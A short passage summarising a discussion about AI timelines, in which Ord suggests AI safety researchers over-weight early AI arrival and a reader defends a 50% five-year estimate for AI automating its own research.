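Ord thinks many people in AI safety have gone further than this reasoning supports. He told Forethought's readers that professionals in the field already prepare heavily for AI to arrive early, and may even be betting on it, though he wasn't sure because nobody can see all their work. In reply, one reader gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating its own research within five years and defended the focus on early dates, partly because the early cases are more dangerous. This reader also usually states probabilities that give little weight to other people's opinions, to avoid starting a cascade.
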